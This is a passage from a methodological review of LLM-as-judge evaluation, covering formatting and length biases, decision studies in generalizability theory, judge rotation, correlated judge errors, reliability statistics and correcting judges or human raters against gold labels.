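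The preference for Markdown varies with the judge and the topic, so a single correction for formatting would be wrong for many combinations of the two. Each topic figure is based on only ten questions. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case part of the preference would be justified.

The last two columns help separate length from completeness. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers without adding facts, and for the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length. A judge that favors only length would choose the longer text in both tests. A judge that responds only to content would choose the complete answer over the truncated one, but not the padded answer over the original. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o come closest to this second pattern. One of the paper's summary claims is that all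 five judges prefer conciseness, but its figures contradict this.

The padding test is flawed because 16 of the 50 "expanded" answers came out shorter than the originals. Soumik counted preferences for the longer text, which in those 16 pairs was the original rather than the padded version.

To check whether people also prefer Markdown, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik concludes that every judge except GPT-4o is biased. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the evidence is strong for the two Gemini models and weak for Llama.

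These percentages measure how consistently a judge prefers Markdown, not how strongly. If Markdown made every answer slightly easier to read, a perfectly consistent judge would choose the Markdown version every time, while people who barely noticed the difference would stay near 50%. Scoring the two versions separately would show how many points the formatting adds.

Changing the prompt only partly reduced the preference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, telling judges to consider the influence of style left the average change in score about the same, at 0.581 with the instruction and 0.566 without it. Soumik suggests converting all answers to the same format before grading, which removes the difference in format regardless of the judge's preference, but also removes any real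 gain in readability.

### A scoring system designed to ignore writing quality

Style matters much less in a system that Walsh and Ivan tested at Acuity Insights, the assessment company where they both work (*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, 2026). Students read about a difficult situation, such as a quarrel between two project leaders, and write what they would do. The test measures skills such as collaboration, and its designers count spelling, grammar, structure and organisation as irrelevant. GPT-5 series models identify relevant features in each response, and a regression trained on human ratings converts those features into a score from 1 to 5.

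Walsh and Ivan chose 545 student responses that covered all 30 questions and the full range of scores, and regraded them after each alteration. The last column shows the change divided by a standard deviation (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Alteration | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Whole response repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
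| Summary of the situation added | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 | +0.16 |
| 30% chance of an error at each character | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% chance of an error at each character | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewritten for a reading grade of 3.2 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten for a reading grade of 13.2 | 3.22 | +0.10 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
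| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Adding a summary of the situation made the responses 77% longer but barely changed the average score. The last two rows rule out score collapse, since the system gave clearly lower scores to responses that didn't fit the question.

The effect of reading level is small but fairly steady. The average score rises by 0.33 points from the simplest version to the most complex, although Walsh and Ivan call the differences negligible or very small only for versions up to about six grades apart. The simplest versions were also the shortest, at 42 words compared with 54 in the originals, so GPT-5 mini may have dropped some content when it rewrote them. Having people check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning would help settle this.

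Walsh and Ivan stress that they tested one system on one assessment. The results may not apply to weaker models or to a judge that gives the score directly, without a separate regression. They also tried only one stock phrase, and a student who memorised several might gain more.

A rewriting experiment can also show that style is not the main cause of a judge's errors. *RealMath-Eval* took 72 student mathematics solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. After rewriting, 88.9% of the scores were still at least two points off, so untidy presentation did not explain most of the errors. Even the small improvement may overstate the effect of presentation, because scores chosen for being far off tend to move closer to the correct value when a judge grades again.

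### Deciding what counts before the analysis

A rewriting experiment measures how much a style changes the score, but whether that change is an error depends on the purpose of the test. A clumsy sentence in a correct proof should not lower the score on a mathematics test, but it can on a writing test, where much of the score is for clarity. Walsh and Ivan draw the same distinction between language tests, which normally reward writing quality, and their own test, which is meant to ignore it.

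Before anyone looks at the scores, the rubric should therefore state which style features count toward quality. Otherwise an evaluator may call a style effect a bias when it helps a rival's model and a sign of quality when it helps their own. For each feature, the evaluator can imagine two answers that differ only in that feature and ask whether they should get different marks. The table shows how the decision might differ between three tests.

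| Difference between the two answers | Mathematics test | Reply to a patient | Essay in a writing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sentences and simpler words | No effect | Higher mark, if the patient understands more | Depends on the style the task asks for |
| Headings and bold | No effect | Higher mark, if urgent advice is easier to find | Usually no effect |
| Spelling errors | No effect, if the meaning is clear | No effect, if the meaning is clear | Lower mark |
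| Padding | No effect | Lower mark | Lower mark |

Length isn't in the table because it combines several things. A rubric can reward completeness and penalise padding, but it shouldn't include a rule about word count unless the task sets a limit.

A definition of irrelevance made in advance also applies to effects that look harmless. Walsh and Ivan's test treats structure and organisation as irrelevant, and repeating a response removes none of its content. By that definition, the 0.29 points that responses lose when repeated are also construct-irrelevant, although the loss gives students no reason to pad their responses and Walsh and Ivan welcome it as a sign that the system rewards precision.

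Human preference cannot settle whether a style effect is irrelevant to quality. Soumik treats a judge's preference as a bias if people don't share it, but people may also prefer formatting that the test should ignore. Voters in the French arena, for example, favoured answers with bold text. This preference is part of quality if the aim is to predict which answers users will like, but a bias if the aim is to compare the models' reasoning.

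A rubric can score clarity separately, so that evaluators can include it or leave it out. This only works if style doesn't also affect the other scores. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, style changed the clarity score most, by 1.185 on average, and clarity scores are partly meant to reflect style. But style also changed the feasibility score by 0.702, the second-largest change, although more confident or elaborate wording doesn't make a research idea easier to carry out.

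## Deciding how many judges, tasks and repeats to use

Once evaluators have estimated the variance components, they can calculate how precise another design would be before running it, which is known as a decision study in generalizability theory. Most benchmarks are meant to show which of two models is better, so the most useful quantity to project is the standard error of the difference between their scores.

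### What cancels between two models

Suppose the same J judges grade Models A and B on the same T tasks. When the analyst subtracts Model B's average score from Model A's, the overall mean, the judge effects, the task effects and the judge-by-task interactions cancel, because they are the same for both models. The models' own effects remain, along with each model's interactions with judges and tasks and the remainder. The errors of the two models are independent, so their variances add up:

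standard error of the difference = √(2 × [σ²(model × task) ÷ T + σ²(model × judge) ÷ J + σ²(remainder) ÷ (T × J)])

Five models graded one another on MT-Bench. When the same judges grade two models, differences in judge severity (a variance of 0.339) cancel out of the comparison. The variance between models (0.435) is what the comparison is meant to detect, so the error comes only from the remaining variance of 0.326, nearly all of which is model-by-judge interaction. The standard error of the difference between two models is therefore √(2 × 0.326) = 0.81 points with one judge and √(2 × 0.326 ÷ 5) = 0.36 with five. Gemini 3 Flash leads GPT-5.2 by 0.03 points, far less than either standard error. If a different judge graded each model, severity would not cancel, and the standard error would be √(2 × (0.339 + 0.326)) = 1.15.

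| Judges | Standard error of a difference | Difference found 80% of the time | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient (Φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.6 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The third column is 2.8 standard errors. A true difference of 1.96 standard errors, which many analysts use as the smallest detectable difference, reaches significance only half the time.

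The standard deviation of 0.81 is an average over all pairs of models, and the judges disagree much more about some pairs than others. Across the five judges, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 has a standard deviation of 0.28 points, while its lead over Qwen 2.5 7B has a standard deviation of 1.25 points. With five judges, the standard error of the gap between the top two models is therefore about 0.13 rather than 0.36, but 0.13 is still four times the gap itself.

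Treating these five judges as the only ones of interest raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.87 to about 0.98 and leaves only the questions and the models' answers as sources of error. Based on the per-model components that Zhu and colleagues published, the standard error of Gemini's 0.03-point lead is then about 0.12 points or less, so the lead could still be due to chance. If the evaluator also treats the 80 questions as fixed, the standard error falls to about 0.02 points, but the lead is still less than two standard errors.

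### Dividing a budget between tasks and judges

Suppose every judge grades every answer and the evaluator can afford N gradings per model, so that T × J = N. The remainder contributes σ²(remainder) ÷ N however the evaluator divides the budget. More tasks mean fewer judges, and the total error is smallest when the model-by-task and model-by-judge terms are equal:

T ÷ J = σ²(model × task) ÷ σ²(model × judge)

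Anand's results on MT-Bench fit this rule. His model-by-task component was 0.286, and his other figures imply a model-by-judge component of about 0.029, so the rule gives roughly ten tasks per judge. The best divisions he found were 30 tasks and 4 judges for 120 gradings, 60 and 6 for 360, and 108 and 10 for 1,080. At every budget he tried, having each judge grade each answer only once worked best.

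With a single judge, adding tasks can't raise the generalizability coefficient above σ²(model) ÷ [σ²(model) + σ²(model × judge)], and the coefficient rises very slowly near that limit. Anand found a limit of 0.798 with MT-Bench's own prompt and reference answers, so no number of tasks would bring one judge to 0.80. Reaching 0.75 took 77 tasks with one judge and 30 with two.

The prompt mattered more than the number of judges. Anand needed 18 judges to reach 0.80 with 30 tasks and a general-purpose rubric, but only 3 with the same number of tasks and MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers.

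Anand also compared these limits with improvements reported in published papers. With one judge and 30 tasks, the smallest significant difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. The median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements measured on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's threshold, which was still 0.54 points with all 80 questions. Some of these improvements may be real, but testing with a single judge couldn't have shown that they would hold with other judges.

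### Scored and pairwise benchmarks

Pairwise grading seems to need fewer judges than scoring. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems (models with particular prompt settings) against GPT-4o mini on 24 tasks, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. The limit for a single judge was 0.986, much higher than for scores.

This coefficient is high partly because the systems were so different, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, with win rates from 10% to 87%. One judge can rank such systems, but it can't separate two with similar win rates. With one judge, two win rates had to differ by 19.1 percentage points for the difference to be significant with 30 tasks, and by 10.1 points with 500. Even with unlimited tasks, the threshold would be about 9 points, or 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), because of the model-by-judge interaction, although its variance was only 0.0011.

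The median improvement in win rate across 53 published comparisons was 7.0 points. For a benchmark of the usual size, 70% of these improvements fall below the threshold with one judge, and 51% do with two. Evaluators who compare close models therefore need several judges in either format. In pairwise grading, they also need to present each pair of answers in both orders, because Anand found an 8.6-point advantage for the answer shown first, which is larger than the median improvement.

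### Rotating the judges

CyclicJudge, the rotation that Zhu and colleagues propose, also works when a model writes several answers per task. The evaluator shuffles the tasks, then the judges take turns grading one answer each, and the cycle continues from one task to the next. With 80 tasks, five judges and one answer per task, each judge grades 16 answers.

The table compares four ways to assign K judges when a benchmark has n tasks and B gradings per task. It leaves out the term σ²(task) ÷ n, which is the same for all four. The last column applies the formulas to Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, with 80 tasks and five gradings per task.

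| Assignment | Error variance of a model's average | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | σ²(judge) + [σ²(answer) + σ²(residual)] ÷ (n × B) | 0.951 |
| All K judges on each answer | [K × σ²(answer) + σ²(residual)] ÷ (n × B) | 0.0070 |
| A random judge for each answer | [σ²(answer) + σ²(judge) + σ²(residual)] ÷ (n × B) | 0.0067 |
| Rotation | [σ²(answer) + σ²(residual)] ÷ (n × B) | 0.0044 |

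Most of the gain comes from using more than one judge. Rotating the judges then removes a third of the error that random assignment leaves. If a model's answers hardly vary, as with Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, having all five judges grade the same answer works as well as rotation.

Rotating judges also improves the rankings, and its advantage over using a single judge grows with more gradings. Increasing the gradings per task from five to 50 cut the share of resamples with the wrong top model from 20% to 0.2% with rotation, but the share stayed at about 50% with a single judge. On MindEval, where four of the five judges ranked the models identically, using a single judge changed the top model in 20% of resamples, while rotation never changed it.

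Rotating judges across tasks cancels only each judge's average offset. If a judge takes half a point off every answer, the other judges' offsets balance this exactly. But if it takes a point off mathematics answers and nothing off essays, the result depends on which tasks it receives, and this part of the error shrinks only as the number of gradings grows. When comparing models, an evaluator can reduce it by having the same judge grade every model's answer to a given task, which cancels the judge-by-task interaction.

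If the five judges represent a wider pool, rotation does not reduce the standard error of 0.36, because that error comes from which five judges are on the panel. Rotation gives roughly the precision of a five-judge panel with only as many gradings as a single judge would need.

### Wordings and repeats

Messing projected the standard error and number of gradings for different designs on AILuminate, the safety benchmark on which judges disagreed mainly about particular responses. His baseline was one judge grading each of the 141 items once, with one wording of the instructions. Three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many gradings. Three judges, five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 3% and require 120 times as many gradings as the baseline.

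Messing's full experiment of 50,760 gradings cost about $12, so the nine-fold design would cost around 30 cents at the same price per grading. The same nine-fold increase could cost too much on a benchmark with long answers and expensive judges. His projections are for the overall share of safe responses, so they can't show how precisely the design would compare two models.

Using more judges also makes scores harder to game. Messing used ratings of political ideology to simulate a developer who submits ten variants of a model and reports the best result. With one judge and one wording, reporting the best result inflated the score by 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Using eight wordings reduced this inflation by 12%, and using three judges reduced it by 30%.

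### When one or two judges are enough

Lin's exam study seems to contradict the case for larger panels. Reliability averaged over all possible panels was 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six, and Lin concludes that one judge is enough.

The flat average doesn't support this conclusion, because Lin's coefficient measures the reliability of one judge's score and should stay about the same however many judges the panel has. The standard formula for the reliability of the average of J judges, each with reliability r, is J × r ÷ [1 + (J − 1) × r]. By this formula, reliability would rise from 0.92 for one judge to 0.96 for two and 0.99 for six. A better argument is that one judge with a rubric was already at 0.92, which leaves little to gain.

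A second judge still protects against a poor choice of judge. Even the least reliable pair among Lin's six judges had a reliability coefficient of 0.869. Repeats added little, since 73% of repeated gradings gave the same score. But these coefficients describe single answers, so they don't show that one or two judges could rank models of similar ability.

### Why correlated errors limit a panel

The formulas so far divide the judges' disagreement by the number of judges. They don't include errors that the judges share, and a larger panel does nothing about those. If each judge's errors have the same variance and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, the average of k judges is only as accurate as this number of independent judges:

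effective number of judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

As k grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ r and never exceeds it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 items, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Five judges would be equivalent to 1.96, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

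The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, an evaluator needs the correct answers to know which judge is best. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and the most reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have had.

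Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority, because Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed. If 55 people chose one reading of an item and 45 chose the other, nine judges that choose the second are all marked wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

This is consistent with the earlier projections. Anand checked whether averaging k judges divides the model-by-judge interaction by k, and the observed values were 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted ones. But an error that the judges share adds nothing to that interaction, so a small standard error doesn't rule one out.

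Kohli's figure also applies to a single verdict, not a whole benchmark. If the judges all misread a task in a way that favours neither model, the resulting noise averages out over many tasks, but if they all overrate one model's style, adding tasks doesn't remove the error.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found even stronger correlations among recent models. The judges compared pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three developers and were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Five small open-weight models with two prompts each were right only 63% of the time on the same pairs but were equivalent to 3.75 independent judges, probably because weak judges often guess and guesses don't correlate.

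A high effective number is therefore not a goal in itself. Combining five small judges with six leading ones raised it to 3.83, but the combined panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second, safety dataset, the combined panel did better, at 71.3% versus 68.0%.

Correlated verdicts also distort significance tests. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, an analyst might pool the 1,000 votes and treat them as independent. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that pools votes this way with one that counts each pair once. In one category of tasks, the pooled test gave a significant result in 79% of the resampled sets, compared with 52% for the other test.

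Adding a second judge can also expose a poor one, but requiring the two to agree may leave many pairs without a result. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used five judges to compare nine systems on 4,000 requests from Chatbot Arena and checked the results against users' votes. The votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked that winner in 22 pairs and were wrong about the same remaining pair, so requiring them to agree did not remove the error. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant result in 14 pairs and was right in only 7. Requiring another judge to agree with Luna left 8 results, 7 of them right, and no result for the other 15 pairs.

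Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair to match the users' choice reliably in 22 of the 23 pairs, while Luna failed to do so in 16 pairs even with up to 100 verdicts. A majority vote of all five judges produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.778 with the users' ranking, compared with 0.889 for each of the two best judges. In this study, the choice of judge mattered more than the number of judges, although the users' votes show what they prefer rather than what is correct.

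### From pilot to final design

1. **State the claim.** The evaluator decides what difference between models would matter and whether the claim is about these judges or about capable judges in general.

2. **Improve the grading before adding judges.** If an official answer exists, it belongs in the judge's prompt. If only the order of the models matters, pairwise grading in both orders may need fewer judges.

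3. **Run a small, fully crossed pilot.** Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats for usable estimates of wording effects and noise, with at least two judges on part of the data. Two judges show very little about how much judges vary, so six or more from different developers are better. With five models, 30 tasks and six judges, one grading of each answer takes 900 gradings. The models should be about as close in ability as those in the final comparison.

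4. **Calculate the number of judges.** If there are enough tasks, finding a difference of d points 80% of the time takes at least 2 × 2.8² × σ²(model × judge) ÷ d² judges. With the component of 0.326 from the 5×5 table, a one-point difference takes six judges. The 95% interval for that component ran from 0.18 to 0.76, so the real requirement could be anywhere from 3 to 12. For a claim about a fixed panel, the evaluator uses the whole panel and skips this step.

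5. **Choose the number of tasks.** In a full crossing, the ratio of the model-by-task component to the model-by-judge component gives the number of tasks per judge. If new tasks are cheap, it is better to rotate the judges and spend each grading on a new task, because adding judges then costs nothing extra.

6. **Run the final design.** For each task, the same judge or judges grade all the models' answers. All the judges also grade a random subset of the tasks, which lets the analyst check whether the pilot's components still hold. A few repeated gradings are enough to monitor noise.

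7. **Analyse tasks, not votes.** The analyst averages the judges' scores within each task before testing a difference, then adds the model-by-judge term to the error if the claim extends beyond the panel. If the claim needs more judges than exist, as it would for the 0.03 points between Gemini and GPT-5.2, the evaluator reports the two models as tied.

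## What the figures cannot show without an outside standard

The variance components show how much a result would change with other judges and tasks, but not whether the result is right. A mistake that every judge makes about a model becomes part of the model effect, as the shared preference for bullet points did in the invented table.

### Shared errors that look like quality

Suppose each model's average score is its true quality plus an error that all the judges share. The variance between models is then:

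σ²(model) = variance of quality + variance of the shared error + 2 × covariance of the two

In this invented example, every judge overrates confident writing, and the weakest model writes most confidently.

| | True quality | Shared error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Model B | 6.5 | +1.0 | 7.5 |
| Model C | 6.0 | +2.0 | 8.0 |

The panel ranks the models exactly backwards, but its scores have the same variance as the true qualities, 0.25. With a relative error variance of 0.05, the generalizability coefficient is 0.25 ÷ 0.30 = 0.83, the same as for a panel that ranked the models correctly. If the shared error were 50% larger, the scores would be 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, and the coefficient would rise to 0.95.

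*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) states as a proposition that neither reliability nor validity (whether a score measures what it is meant to) limits the other. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, but its choices don't depend on the answers' quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that high test–retest reliability often hid severe position bias in real judges. Swapping the order of the answers exposes that bias, but there is no similarly simple test for a mistaken preference that all judges share.

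Judges can also agree with each other when the question they are asked is the wrong one. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that looked for false statements in the outputs of cooperating AI agents. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted it as the agent's own hallucination. Three new judges then labelled separately whether each output mentioned a false fact and whether it asserted one. Their labels for mentions agreed fairly well with the original judge's (kappa between 0.65 and 0.72), but their labels for assertions agreed less well (0.36 to 0.41). Asking more judges the original question would therefore have seemed to confirm the inflated count.

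Choosing judges from different developers does little to prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different developers and 0.40 between Gemini models. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, yet the judges shared about two thirds of their errors.

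Even adding a different kind of judge may not show why judges and human raters disagree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Both kinds of judge may read rubrics too literally or hesitate to give top marks, but human raters' unstated conventions could also explain the shared errors, and the data can't separate these causes.

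### One judge's reliability can describe the answers instead

Many evaluators have only one judge, and some borrow statistics from educational testing that need neither a second judge nor gold labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Louis Zhu (2026) tested three of these statistics on answers with known content.

The test set had 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them. A distractor, a sentence on the same topic with different content, often replaced a missing claim. In one answer about refrigerators, the distractor reversed the direction of heat flow.

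Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether each claim was present. It gave usable output for 180 answers and got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. Nearly all its errors were lenient. It marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present and 0.1% of the present claims as missing.

One of the three statistics is KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, meaning how far the items of a test rank the answers in the same way:

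KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × [1 − sum of p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the total scores]

K is the number of claims on the checklist, and p is the share of answers that the judge credits with a given claim. KR-20 was 0.522 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones. Because a perfect judge would have scored almost the same on these answers, 0.522 is not evidence that Haiku is a mediocre judge.

The two KR-20 values are nearly equal partly by coincidence. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470, but Haiku's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised it again. With only 13 questions left in the usable data, the 95% interval for the difference between the two values runs from −0.073 to +0.074.

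In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when the answers were all about equally complete, to 0.68, when they varied widely. KR-20 was 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate on one simulated set, and 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set.

KR-20 can't isolate the judge's effect because every verdict comes from the same judge and prompt. If the judge wrongly accepts several claims in one answer, the error becomes part of that answer's effect. If it accepts the same missing claim in many answers, the claim looks easy. Other errors end up in the remainder, and no later calculation can extract them.

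Repeating the same prompt measures only the randomness in the judge's output. Rewording the instructions provides a variance component that belongs to the judge, but three wordings give a very imprecise estimate. In Louis Zhu's simulations of a judge that never varied under a fixed wording, the wording component averaged 0.177 across studies, with a standard deviation of 0.183.

The other two statistics concern pass/fail decisions. Φ(λ), a version of the dependability coefficient for a pass mark λ, is a ratio of squared distances from that mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer list and estimates how often a decision based on the ten would match one based on the whole list. The table gives the results for a pass mark of five claims, with KR-20 for comparison.

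| Statistic | Haiku's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Φ(λ) | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass/fail decisions that match gold | 0.928 | 1.000 |

Φ(λ) and Livingston–Lewis accuracy are both higher for Haiku than for a perfect judge. Only the last row shows how often Haiku was right, and it requires gold labels. Louis Zhu therefore recommends also calculating every coefficient on the gold labels. If a coefficient's two values are close, it mostly reflects the answers and the checklist.

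The share of correct decisions also depends on how the analyst treats unusable outputs. Counting all 30 as wrong lowers the share from 0.928 to 0.795. The test was probably easier than ordinary grading, because the claims appeared word for word in the answers.

### Whether verdicts follow the judge's own rubric scores

An evaluator without gold labels can still check whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on separate criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers used regressions, some of which allowed for curves and interactions, to predict the verdict from the five scores.

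| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts that the five scores leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges, all older models, don't apply the rubric faithfully. However, the instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion should count in the subject at hand. A single regression over all the questions uses the same weights for every subject, so some of the unexplained variance may come from judges following this instruction.

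The judges also barely distinguished the criteria, since most pairs had rank correlations above 0.93. Internal consistency was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style, as measured by Cronbach's alpha, which extends KR-20 to scores with more than two values.

Louis Zhu replies that comparing judges on one benchmark removes the influence of the answers, but a judge with a higher alpha still isn't necessarily more accurate. A judge that overrates one model on every question is more consistent than one that makes occasional random mistakes, so it can have a higher alpha even if its ranking of the models is worse.

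When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into leaderboard ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. They argue that the conversion hides the judges' inconsistency. Combining verdicts from hundreds of questions removes much of the noise anyway, so the close fit doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. It also doesn't show that the judges applied the rubric.

### What gold labels cost

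| Standard | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Writing and checking one answer per task | Only covers tasks with a definite answer, and exact matching can reject correct answers in other words |
| Constructed answers | Writing the parts, such as 150 claims and 150 distractors for Louis Zhu's 15 questions | No candidate model wrote them, so they can't show favouritism toward one |
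| People with a reference answer | Several labels per answer | Depends on the reference being right |
| Expert raters | Reading every answer in full, usually several times | Experts differ in severity and make mistakes |

*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, made a modest check of its judge against human labels. At least two people used the reference answer to label each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and the judge matched the human labels 92.67% of the time. Expert ratings take more work. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, three experts each rated 72 reports for breadth, depth and overall quality, a total of 648 ratings.

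Gold labels need to cover every candidate model, because a shared error changes the ranking only when it affects some models more than others. Suppose two models' answers contain 50% and 55% of the required claims. With Haiku's measured error rates, they would score about 55% and 60%, in the same order. But if Haiku marked 25% of the weaker model's missing claims as present, that model would score 62% and rank above the stronger one. The human check for *AMA-Bench* used only GPT-5.2's answers, so it couldn't have detected this problem.

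With expert grades for some answers from each model, an evaluator can correct the judges' averages:

corrected average = judges' average on all tasks − (judges' average − experts' average on the labelled answers)

Suppose the judges give Model A an average score of 7.9 over 500 tasks and Model B 7.4. Experts then grade 50 randomly chosen answers from each model, and the judges' scores for these answers are higher than the experts' by an average of 0.9 points for Model A and 0.2 for Model B. The corrected averages are 7.0 and 7.2. If the gap between judges and experts on a single answer has a standard deviation of 1.5, the two corrections add a standard error of about 0.30 to the difference between the models. Model B's lead is therefore uncertain, but the evidence no longer supports Model A's original lead. Halving that standard error would take 400 expert-graded answers instead of 100.

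An evaluator can label extra answers on which judges disagree, but also needs to label a random sample of the rest, because labelling only disputed answers would miss the errors on which all judges agree. In one of Messing's experiments, items whose labels varied more across judges and settings were also more often wrong (a correlation of −0.68 between variance and accuracy). People and judges also have difficulty with different cases. Cong and colleagues measured how far ratings departed from what the rating model predicted, and these departures correlated at only 0.145 between people and judges.

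### Correcting the human raters

Human labels contain errors too. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, call the "gold standards" used to train models "often biased and almost always noisy". In the same experiment by Messing, nine people read 50 responses about state institutions and judged which country each one favoured. They agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38), but their combined judgments had a reliability of 0.85. Under the standard formula for averaging raters, three people would reach only about 0.65, and reaching 0.80 would take about seven.

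Averaging over three judges and three temperatures matched the human majority on 80% of the responses, compared with an average of 76.3% for a single judge with one prompt and temperature.

As with judges, differences in severity distort comparisons when different experts grade different models. Suppose Expert 1 gives Model A's answers an average of 6.0, and Expert 2 gives Model B's answers an average of 6.5. On 20 answers that both graded, Expert 1 averages one point lower. After adjusting for this difference, Model A leads by 0.5 points.

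*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the many-facet Rasch model for this purpose, with the human rater's severity in place of the judge's. It also considers centrality, a rater's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. If every expert grades every answer, as in *DRBench Pro*, comparisons between models need no correction for constant differences in severity.

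A rater's severity may not be constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the usual assumptions that severity is the same for every subject and doesn't depend on grading order. Giving each expert the answers in a different random order keeps a gradual change in severity from favouring one model.

For yes-or-no labels, the Dawid–Skene model estimates how often each rater catches errors and how often each flags sound answers. Suppose 10% of answers contain an error. Rater 1 catches 90% of the errors but flags 20% of the sound answers, and Rater 2 catches 60% and flags 2%. An answer that only Rater 1 flags has a 17% chance of containing an error, compared with 29% for one that only Rater 2 flags. A simple vote would treat both cases as ties. Han and colleagues extend the model to allow for differences between items, such as their difficulty.

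These corrections rely on differences between raters, so they can't remove a mistake that all the raters make. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that rules that ignore the quality being judged reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Agreement with human labels is therefore weaker evidence of validity than it seems, particularly if the raters were influenced by style.

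### A reporting template

A published result should include enough detail for readers to see which claims it supports. Messing documented his models, settings and prompts using GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist that about 80 experts agreed on. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also treats unreadable outputs, and any verdict the software assigns in their place, as part of a judge's reliability.

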